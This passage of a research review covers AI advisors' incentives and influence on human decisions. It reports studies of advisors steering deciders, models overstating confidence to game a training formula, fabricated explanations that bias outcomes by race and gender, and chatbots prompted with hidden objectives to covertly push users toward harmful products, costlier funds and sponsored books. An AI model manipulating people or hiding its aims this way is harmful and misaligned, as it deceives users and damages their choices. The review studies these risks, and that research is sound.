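Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. Models trained only on their own accuracy learned to steer the decider. They became very accurate about the option taken but much less accurate about the options as a whole, and the decider's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the decider's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson applied zero-sum training to models that had already learned to steer, and it reduced the steering. When the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model, zero-sum training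 worked faster than removing the reward for steering.

These experiments gave the training procedure direct access to the effect of each forecast on the decision, so they test the incentive more than they predict how a commercial model would behave. The theory also leaves out advisors with different information and advisors with outside stakes. Suppose each advisor's owner earned 0.3 whenever the company launched B. Both advisors could then give A a chance of 0.09. An advisor that switched to the truth would win 0.26 from its rival, but its owner would lose the 0.3, so neither advisor would switch.

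### Keeping the advice out of its own evaluation

All these scores assume that someone observes the outcome independently. In practice, an advisor's report can affect how the outcome is recorded, as when a doctor reads the advice before entering the diagnosis used to score it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes that advice should be allowed to influence the decision but not the verdict that determines the advisor's pay. For example, if an AI agent recommends a plan for moving a company's software to new servers, the company could base the agent's pay on hidden tests and later audits. A language model that has read the agent's sales pitch would be a poor judge of the result.

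Some influence usually leaks through. Let ε be the most that a report can shift the probability of any verdict, *L* the most that pay can vary with the verdict, *D* the advisor's stake in the decision, and γ the amount by which honesty would beat the best lie if there were no leak or stake. Honest advice is safe if

γ > D + 2Lε

Suppose pay varies by up to $100, a report can shift the verdict by three percentage points, and honesty would otherwise earn the advisor $8 more than lying. This leak can reduce that advantage by up to $6, so the advisor still does better by being honest if its stake is less than $2. Multiplying all payments by ten raises that limit to $20. But if the report can shift the verdict by five points, the leak can cancel up to $10, which is more than the $8 advantage, and raising pay doesn't help because both amounts grow in proportion. The company then has to reduce the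 leak, for instance by settling a random share of cases against a reference that the report can't affect.

This doesn't solve the problem of products A and B. In that example, the advisor had no influence over whether B succeeded but still gained by getting the company to launch it. Della Penna says the method protects an incentive to be honest that another scoring rule must provide, and that it doesn't prevent collusion.

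### Competing advisors with different biases

Unlike the designer of a scoring rule, a person choosing among commercial AI products usually doesn't control any part of an advisor's reward. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can produce honest advice when every available advisor has the wrong goals.

The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' goals is close to the decider's goal, apart from a constant. In mathematical terms, the decider's goal lies near the convex hull of the advisors' goals. No single advisor has to be well aligned, and nobody has to know the weights.

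Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs, and each drug's maker supplies an advisor. Drug X is right for 40% of patients and drug Y for the other 60%. Both advisors value a correct prescription at 1, but each also gains 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its company's drug, so each always prefers that the doctor prescribe that drug. But the doctor prescribes exactly one of the two, so the average of the advisors' utilities is the patient's benefit plus 1.

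With only one of these advisors, the doctor is right 60% of the time, no better than without advice. Out of every 100 patients, X's advisor would recommend X to all who need it and to 40 who don't. Y's advisor would recommend Y to everyone.

Suppose both advisors commit to a policy, as in Bayesian persuasion, and the doctor consults them both. Their rewards add up to 2*q* + 2, where *q* is the fraction of the time she is right. Under full honesty the total is 4, of which X's advisor gets 1.8 and Y's gets 2.2. If she is ever wrong, the total is below 4, so at least one advisor gets less than it would under full honesty. That advisor can get its full-honesty reward by revealing everything, because the doctor will then know the right drug whatever the other advisor says. Therefore, the doctor makes no mistakes in any equilibrium.

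Collina and colleagues prove more generally that if the weighted average is within ε of the decider's goal, then in every equilibrium the decider does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned advisor. In Yachbes and Tardos's model, by contrast, a single misaligned AI gets the person at most halfway to a perfect score.

The proof requires that a perfectly aligned advisor could tell the decider enough to find the best option. This requirement does not apply if the decider tests all the advisors and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might when it signs a contract. A company whose advisor loses the contract still cares which drugs the hospital prescribes, so it would rather offer honest advice than let a rival win with biased advice.

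Another version covers people who make mistakes, but its guarantee is very weak in practice. It assumes that the decider and the advisors have overlapping information and talk for many rounds. With two options, the paper's formula gives a worst case of more than 100 trillion rounds to estimate each option's value to within 0.1 with 95% probability, though real conversations might need far fewer.

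### Evidence for the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of advisors can match a person's goals when no single advisor does. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios, using one prompt to represent the human and 100 reworded versions of it to represent imperfectly aligned advisors. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single advisor. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the reduction was between 71% and 75%. A plain average of the film advisors did worse than the best one alone, so the choice of weights matters.

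The researchers also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Again, a weighted mixture of the models usually came closer to a person's answers than any single model did.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error, and the guarantee depends on the largest gap. A mixture could match a person on nearly every question and still be far off on the one where the advisors have the strongest incentive to mislead. The guarantee can hold despite gaps on outcomes that would never arise, but that helps only if someone can tell which outcomes those are.

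Collina and colleagues also simulated the contest for a single contract, with up to six advisors and a handful of options. The decider always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better. Adding a second advisor usually improved the decider's result significantly.

### Shared biases, side payments and hard games

Competition can't cancel a bias that every advisor shares. Suppose some of the doctor's patients need no drug. Both advisors gain when she prescribes something, and no weighting of their goals removes that common interest. The best mixture still differs from her goal by 0.5, so the theorem's bound on her loss is 1, the full value of a correct decision.

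Language models from different companies may well share biases too, since developers train them on similar text and similar human feedback. Collina and colleagues show that independent errors would average out if each model matched the user's goal in expectation. But with ten options and ten possible states of the world, it takes about 1,660 such models for their formula to guarantee, with 95% probability, a gap no larger than 0.05. Fewer might be enough, but no market offers close to that many independently developed models.

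Advisors could also collude. In an equilibrium, no advisor can gain by changing its own policy alone, but advisors may still gain by changing their policies together and making side payments. Suppose X's company gains 4 from each prescription of its drug and Y's company gains 1. Giving Y's advisor four times the weight of X's cancels the biases exactly, so the theorem still implies honest advice. But each time a patient who needs Y gets X instead, X's advisor gains 3 and Y's loses 2. X's company could pay Y's company 2.5 per patient to keep quiet, and both would gain. Zero-sum scores are safer against collusion because a joint lie can't increase the advisors' total score, but they lose this protection when the advisors also have a common stake in the decision.

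Even advisors that don't collude may never reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hossain and others on persuasion with several senders, which proves that in the worst cases the decider can't efficiently work out the best response to the advisors' policies, and the advisors can't efficiently find an equilibrium. In the small simulated contests, advisors did reach one by taking turns to improve their offers. A doctor consulting several large language models faces a far bigger game. The theorem also assumes that she knows how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her.

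## Experiments with people: advice adjusted to improve the joint decision

The models described so far rely on assumptions about how people respond to advice. Other researchers have recorded or simulated those responses and adjusted the advice to fit them, usually to improve the final decision. Some change what the advisor learns to recommend, and others change only how the advice appears on screen.

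### Training for the cases people will accept

If people ignore an advisor whenever it sounds unsure, its accuracy in those cases makes no difference to the outcome. Bansal and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective in 2020. As before, a correct decision is worth 1, β is the cost of a mistake, λ is the cost of working the case out alone, and *q* is the person's own accuracy. Let *h* be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The team's expected utility in each training case is

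ψ = (1 + β)·h − β, if the person accepts the recommendation

ψ = (1 + β)·q − β − λ, if the person works alone

The person accepts if the model's confidence reaches the threshold given earlier, and training minimizes −ψ. The second line doesn't contain *h*, so training can make the model less accurate on cases that the person will work out alone if this makes it more accurate on cases where the person will accept.

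Bansal and colleagues tested two types of model on four real datasets about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, with a simulated user who was never wrong. Expected utility rose in six of the eight comparisons, but actual utility fell in all eight, so the mismatch already described for the hospital data also appeared in other datasets. On one credit dataset, a linear model learned to give low-confidence predictions for every applicant, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 48%. The user then made every decision, and actual utility fell from 0.575 to 0.5.

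The formula may explain part of this. With β at 1, a recommendation made with 80% confidence scores 0.6 if it is right and −0.6 if it is wrong, instead of 1 or −1. If such recommendations are right 80% of the time, they score 0.36 on average, although their real value is 0.6. The user's work alone is worth 0.5, so the model can raise its score by sounding so unsure that the user rejects the recommendation. It can raise its score further by claiming to be 100% sure, because the average is then the full 0.6. The formula isn't a proper scoring rule, and it rewards the advisor for overstating its confidence in advice that people accept, although Bansal and colleagues describe expected utility as rewarding calibrated beliefs. Except in the credit example, the retrained models generally made more high-confidence predictions.

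### Deciding when to stay silent

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, replaced the perfectly rational user with an acceptance model. Their algorithm, TeamRules, gives advice in the form of if-then rules and chooses the rules that minimize

L = Σ [p(aᵢ)·1(yᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ) + α·1(ŷᵢ ≠ hᵢ)]

The sum runs over the training cases. In case *i*, yᵢ is the correct answer, ŷᵢ is the algorithm's recommendation, hᵢ is the person's own first answer, and p(aᵢ) is the predicted probability that the person would accept advice that contradicts it. Each 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The penalty α accounts for the time and effort of dealing with a contradiction, measured in wrong decisions, so an α of 0.1 means that ten contradictions count as much as one mistake. An error in the advice counts in proportion to how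 likely the person is to accept it. In use, the advisor stays silent if no rule covers the case or if the predicted probability of acceptance is below one half.

The researchers tested TeamRules on simulated people. "Rational" people accepted advice only on the kinds of cases where they were weak, "irrational" people accepted it only where they were strong, and "neutral" people were mostly rational. The table gives the share of wrong final decisions on a dataset of loan applications, with α set to zero.

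| Simulated person | Working alone | With TeamRules | With rules fitted to the person's past decisions | With rules fitted only for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

The acceptance model helped mainly by preventing harm. TeamRules gave irrational people no advice, while the accuracy-only rules nearly doubled their mistakes. With neutral people, probably the most realistic of the three, it removed fewer than two mistakes in every hundred decisions, even though it predicted exactly what they would accept.

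In the 2024 version by Wolczynski and colleagues, the loss for each case is

L = p̂(a)·V(y, ŷ) + (1 − p̂(a))·V(y, h) + α·1(ŷ ≠ h)

V(y, d) is the penalty for making decision *d* when *y* is correct, so a missed disease can carry a larger penalty than a false alarm. The estimated probability of acceptance, p̂(a), now depends on both the person's confidence and the advisor's. In 2022 the advisor could only choose where to be accurate, but now it can also win acceptance by choosing rules with a higher confidence figure. That figure is the share of training cases in which the rule was right, so the advisor can't invent it.

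The advisor speaks only if speaking lowers the expected loss. If every mistake adds 1 to the loss and a contradiction is right with probability *r*, the advisor speaks when p̂(a)·(2r − 1) is greater than α. With an *r* of 0.7 and an α of 0.1, it would speak to someone with a 30% chance of accepting its advice, but not to someone with a 20% chance.

One simulated doctor diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men but only 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. Most of the patients were men, but women made up 65% of the cases in which TeamRules contradicted the doctor. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as advice from a model trained only for accuracy. A version of TeamRules without the acceptance model also gave accurate advice about women, but its advice was less convincing and corrected fewer mistakes.

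In another simulation, a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm. TeamRules lowered the weighted total of the doctor's mistakes, but it raised their number by 17.6% by pushing the doctor towards diagnosing the disease. When it contradicted the doctor, its average stated confidence was 86.5%, but it was right only 35% of the time. The stated confidence was based on how often each rule was right across all the patients it covered. This doctor was usually right, so a disagreement was evidence that the rule was wrong. The accuracy-only model had the same problem, with 95.5% confidence and 34% accuracy. An advisor's confidence can therefore match its overall accuracy and still mislead the doctor when they disagree, which is the only time the advice could change the doctor's decision.

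None of this work tested the trained advisor with real people. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) criticizes earlier training methods of this kind for assuming that people follow simple, fixed rules about when to rely on an AI, and proposes a probabilistic model of reliance.

### Inflated confidence

Changing the advisor's displayed confidence is much simpler than retraining the advisor. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) changed the displayed confidence in experiments with people, reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered a question by moving a pointer along a scale, with one answer at each end and "uncertain" in the middle. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could move their pointer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

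There were four tasks, each with 32 questions.

| Task | People's accuracy alone | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the period of a painting | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Choose the US city in a photograph | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Detect sarcasm in a Reddit post | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Judge a person's income from census data | 70.1% | 78.1% |

The researchers first collected responses from 246 people in the United States, who changed their answers after about half of the advice. One small neural network learned to predict whether a person would move the pointer, and another learned to predict how far. The researchers then searched for the distortion of the confidence figure that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. In odds, the distortion is

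stated odds = e^β · (original odds)^α

When α is 1 and β is 0, the displayed confidence matches the advisor's own. Raising β to 1 would display 60% confidence as 80%, and no advice would appear with less than 73% confidence. The best fit had a large β, so even the advisor's weakest guesses appeared fairly confident. The distortion never changed which answer the advisor recommended.

For the test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly showed them either honest or inflated confidence figures. Inflation improved people's accuracy and their confidence in the correct answer on nearly all the tasks. Another 50 people per task in the United Kingdom did the painting and city tasks. With inflated figures, their final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. With the American and British results combined, the improvement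 in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate, as one would expect, since accepting advice helps more when the advice is more often right. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use.

### The same change with a weaker advisor

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect on accuracy. They asked 126 people to identify the city in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

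| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Improvement in accuracy | Participants who judged the AI's calibration correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | not compared here |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

In both studies, inflated confidence made people more responsive to the advice. But people in the city task were already right about 65% of the time on their own, so the AI was only five points better, compared with 26 points on the paintings. If people accepted advice blindly, an extra ten points of acceptance would add 2.6 points of accuracy on the paintings and only half a point on the city task. The actual result was worse because people had been rejecting some of the wrong advice, and the inflated figures raised the rate at which they adopted wrong advice from 28% to 41%. Vodrahalli and colleagues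 also fitted their distortion to data on how people responded, while Li and colleagues shifted the average by ten points.

If a person knows something the AI doesn't, a confidence figure calibrated only to the AI's information can be wrong for the cases the person is weighing, as it was when TeamRules contradicted the simulated doctor. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a theoretical explanation of this problem by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez. A system can correct for it by also calibrating its figures against the person's own confidence. The displayed figure would then differ from the model's original estimate, but it would guide that person more accurately without exaggerating.

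### Shaping the decider's self-confidence

An advisor could also change how confident the person feels in their own judgment, without altering its own figures. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) estimated what this might achieve. In the experiment, 121 people each read 20 short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI prediction, described at random as coming from a system with 51% or 80% accuracy, and could change their answer.

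The researchers split the decisions at the median level of self-confidence and counted how often people adopted a prediction that contradicted their own.

| AI prediction | Acceptance when self-confidence was high | Acceptance when it was low |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| Wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 47.6% is the relative rise from 27.9% to 41.2%, not a rise in accuracy. It assumes someone has perfect control over people's confidence, a scenario Takayanagi and colleagues call unrealistic. The calculation also attributes the difference between these groups of decisions to self-confidence, but the questions people felt less sure about may have been of a different kind.

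The scenario also requires a system that can tell when the AI is right, so that it can lower people's confidence before good advice and raise it before bad advice. Such a system could simply correct the bad advice instead. Lowering everyone's confidence would be a poor substitute because, on the table's figures, acceptance of correct advice would rise by 13 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 22. Decisions would improve only if the AI were right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

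Takayanagi and colleagues tested two possible parts of a real intervention. Simple models predicted whether a person's confidence was high or low with about 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and people were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than after the neutral one. The correlation between the strength of the sentiment and confidence was weak, at 0.22. The researchers suggest that a system could rewrite summaries for experts who have lost confidence during a market shock, so that these experts don't defer to a less accurate AI. But changing the tone of the evidence might also change which way the experts expect the price to move.

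*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's stated confidence. Among overconfident people, this improved calibration for those who had been surer than the AI but worsened it for those who had been less sure. An advisor that overstates its confidence could therefore leave some users with a less accurate view of their own ability.

### Altered explanations

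Many AI advisors explain a recommendation by scoring how much each feature of the case counted for or against it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether changing those scores could steer people while the recommendation stayed the same. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year (the AI model was right 76% of the time), whether a defendant would reoffend within two years (62%), whether a text was biased (79%), or whether a text was toxic (86%).

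Li and Yin first had 272 people make 15 decisions each. Some saw explanations from LIME or SHAP, two standard methods for producing such scores. Others saw explanations in which the researchers had hidden or exaggerated some scores. For each task, the researchers then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. These acceptance models correctly predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions.

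The next step was to search for explanations that would lead people to a chosen decision:

minimize loss(H(x, m, e′), t) over e′, subject to sign(Σe′) = m

Here *x* is the case, *m* is the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), e′ is the list of scores in the new explanation, H is the predicted human decision and *t* is the target decision. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the person choosing the target. The condition requires the scores to add up in favour of the recommendation. Li and Yin started each search with random scores, adjusted them in small steps, and averaged the results of five searches.

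The scores in the new explanation had to favour the AI's prediction overall, but nothing else connected them to the AI's reasoning. The method doesn't even need access to the AI that made the recommendation, so the explanations were closer to invented than edited. For example, if the AI predicted a high income and the target was a low one, the search could arrange the scores in whatever pattern people tended to find unconvincing, as long as they still favoured a high income overall.

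#### A benign target

For the benign test, Li and Yin set the target using a statistical method that combined the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements. The combined answers were generally more accurate than either source alone, so the explanations encouraged people to accept advice that was probably right and reject advice that was probably wrong.

Compared with LIME and SHAP, the new explanations significantly improved people's accuracy on the tasks involving income, reoffending and biased texts. They made no significant difference on toxic texts, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. Li and Yin recruited the 276 people in the benign test separately, so participants were not randomly assigned between that test and the comparison groups. They adjusted for differences such as age, education and trust in AI, but other differences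 could have affected the results.

#### An adversarial target

For the adversarial test, Li and Yin changed the targets to favour one group over another. The altered explanations pushed people to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They also pushed people to call texts biased if they leaned Democratic but not Republican, and toxic if they targeted white people but not black people. This time Li and Yin randomly assigned participants to see altered, LIME or SHAP explanations, and 310 saw the altered ones.

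The researchers measured unfairness by comparing error rates between the groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they don't. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives on the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives on the biased-text task. The increase in the false-positive gap on the toxic-text task was borderline significant. Three of the eight comparisons (two measures on four tasks) were clearly significant.

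Everyone working on the same case saw the same AI recommendation, so an audit of the recommendations alone would have found no difference between the groups. The benign and adversarial versions used the same acceptance models and search, and differed only in the target. Records of how people react are enough to build either version, as in the theory of learned response functions, and Li and Yin call for companies to secure such records.

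#### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, clarity, satisfaction and fit with their own reasoning, and rated their trust in the AI. The altered explanations scored about the same as the real ones in both tests. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they didn't ask whether anyone suspected tampering. Judging by the ratings, though, a company relying on user satisfaction would probably have missed the problem.

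No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to explanations written by language models.

### What short tasks can show

These experiments changed only how the recommendations were presented, so they are good evidence that presentation affects decisions. They are weaker evidence that the same changes would improve decisions at work.

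One reason is that the researchers already knew the correct answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues used them to fit their distortion, and Li and Yin could check that their benign target was usually right. A hospital may learn the correct diagnosis months later, or never. If its developers used the AI's own answer as the target instead, the method would aim to get people to accept that answer even when it was wrong.

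The participants also had little chance to discover the changes. They answered 15 to 40 questions, and in the main tasks nobody told them whether the AI had been right. Most were members of the public judging unfamiliar cases, without the private knowledge that a doctor or loan officer might have. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test experts, and that people might adapt to the altered figures over time.

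### After people find out

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people, and this time told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During ten practice questions, participants also learned whether each of their final answers was correct, and afterwards they saw the AI's overall accuracy. They then answered 30 more questions without feedback.

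Among those with the overconfident AI, 74% recognized the problem, up from 26%. They adopted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more good advice. They adopted 46% of the advice, compared with 70% without the warning and 59% for people with the calibrated AI in the same experiment. Their accuracy improved by 8 points, about the same as the 7.2 points without the warning, while the calibrated AI's users gained 12.5. The warning also reduced trust in the AI's predictions, though these were as accurate as before.

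People who received the same feedback about a calibrated AI didn't become less trusting, so the feedback alone probably didn't cause the drop. But the inflated figures in this experiment were harmful to begin with, and none of these studies told people about an adjustment that was helping them. If people also lost trust after learning about a helpful adjustment, their decisions could suffer most in tasks like the paintings, where inflation had helped most, because they would be rejecting a much better advisor.

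People may also adjust without a warning. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better over repeated trials at judging when an AI was right, even when its confidence figures were distorted or inverted. Someone who learns that "90%" really means 70% will discount it, so inflating it will have less benefit. The developers could then inflate the figure further, but that would start the same spiral as between the loan manager and the algorithm.

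Telling people where an AI does well and badly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on keeping anything from them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this with 225 people in three domains by describing how the AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could significantly improve joint performance, both by helping people correct the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it where it was more accurate. However, people have to remember the descriptions, and developers have to update them whenever the AI changes.

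## Experiments with people: advisors that serve someone else's goal

Li and Yin altered the AI's explanations to favour one group over another but kept its recommendation the same. A language model can go further and argue for whatever option its operator prefers. Several research teams have prompted a model to promote a particular option and counted how many people moved towards it. Because the goal came from a prompt, these experiments measure how a self-serving advisor can affect people, but not whether training would produce one.

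### A hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people talk through decisions with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some chose products for an imagined buyer, such as a fitness tracker within a set budget. Others chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns.

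The control group's assistant tried to help. A second assistant had a secret target among the harmful options. Under its prompt, it would earn 100 points if the person came to prefer the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency.

| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the good option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the good option |
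|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on harmful purchases, which would narrow the gap from 33 points to 27.)

The list of tactics added no clear benefit, but with only about 39 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. Even the simpler prompt included the person's personality scores and instructions to consider their beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. A model given only an objective might have influenced people less.

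The researchers didn't ask whether people suspected a hidden motive, but in the purchase decisions, 13% of people with the second assistant and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of one. Fewer than 10% did so in the emotional decisions. Most people in every group called the assistant helpful. All the decisions were hypothetical.

### Two funds, one of them worse

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment at the University of Bayreuth with real payments and a choice that had a provably right answer. Each investor decided how much to put into an index fund, from 15 to 100 units, in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units, the first provider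 leaves 0.91 × 48 = 43.7 units before any growth, and the second leaves 0.97 × 44 = 42.7. The first is therefore better for that investor whatever the index does, while the second is better for investments of 67 units or more.

In a control group of 300 investors who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. Another 600 investors consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, 600 consulted the same chatbot presented as their bank's, 600 consulted another participant, and 200 consulted someone who reported working as a financial advisor. A random draw decided which provider the advisor would promote. Human advisors earned £2.50 if the investor chose that provider. With the bank's chatbot, a participant playing the bank earned the money instead.

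| Advisor | Investors choosing the better provider when the advisor promoted the worse one | When the advisor promoted the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Bank's chatbot | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Lay person | 48.8% | 80.1% |
| Financial professional | 38.4% | 82.2% |

The chatbots had significantly more influence than the lay advisors in both directions. Their advantage over the professionals was smaller and less certain. When the researchers simply asked the model which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from the instruction, not from confusion about fees.

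On these figures, the neutral chatbot improves choices only if it promotes the better provider more than about 55% of the time. Bad advice did the most harm to people who were good at the task. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 88% chose correctly without advice, but 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse provider. Among those who invested less, 28% chose correctly without advice, and at least 74% did when a chatbot promoted the better provider.

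However, investors had little reason to check the arithmetic. Under the paper's payment formula, choosing the better provider was worth less than 9 pence on average, no matter how much a person invested. People most commonly sent the advisor a single message. They may have accepted a plausible answer because working out the right one wasn't worth the trouble.

Greubel and colleagues measured satisfaction, which is weak evidence of whether people noticed. Investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

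### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a shopping experiment that measured detection directly. In it, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book by chance. The control group used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

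| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Listing sponsored books first barely mattered, so nearly all of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but halved its effect relative to chance.

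People could then swap their book for $1. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs was about 5 percentage points lower. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so choosing one did far less harm than choosing the worse fund.

### When several answers are defensible

Many decisions have no provably right answer, so an advisor can steer people without recommending anything bad. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai's *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three anonymized drug companies, chosen for their comparable appeal, as long-term investments. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned without regard to the participant's own. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their values and to facts such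 as job, age and income. The control group received the same recommendation and evidence without this personalization.

With the personal details, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking. Nobody had told them that this ranking was arbitrary. They recognized the tailoring, rating it 5.6 out of 7 against 3.4 in the control group, and felt more influenced. But they didn't rate the AI as any more trustworthy, intelligent or correct.

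The personal details made no difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each company. Across both groups, the gap between people's 0-to-100 ratings of the AI's first and last choices shifted by an average of about 27 points in the AI's favour. If the conversation had had no influence, the average shift would have been about zero.

Experts also followed arbitrary advice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and make a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

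A fifth coin flip, for the final recommendation, had a smaller and uncertain effect of 17 points. But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When the specialists justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking experts to explain their decisions may therefore reveal little about who influenced those decisions.

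### Political opinions

Covert persuasion has had much less success in politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The control group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

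Secrecy may explain only part of this difference. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets gives it few chances to argue about economic policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had less time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world.

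Unlike a voter, a person who asks for advice raises the subject themselves, often has no firm view, and has to choose soon. It also matters less whether the effect lasts. An investor who picks a more expensive fund keeps paying its fees after forgetting the argument for it. The bookselling chatbot had only one session, and 41% of people chose a sponsored book even when it had to hide its purpose. The eight-week result is more relevant to an advisor trying to change something its users haven't asked about, such as their general trust in AI.

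How convincing people find an advisor can also be a poor guide to what they will do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people found AI advisors more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, yet they donated no differently from people with no advisor. But in one experiment in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

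### Naming the source

One common proposal is to tell people when advice comes from an AI. Greubel and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act has generally required this since August 2026, but doesn't make companies reveal whose interests the system serves.

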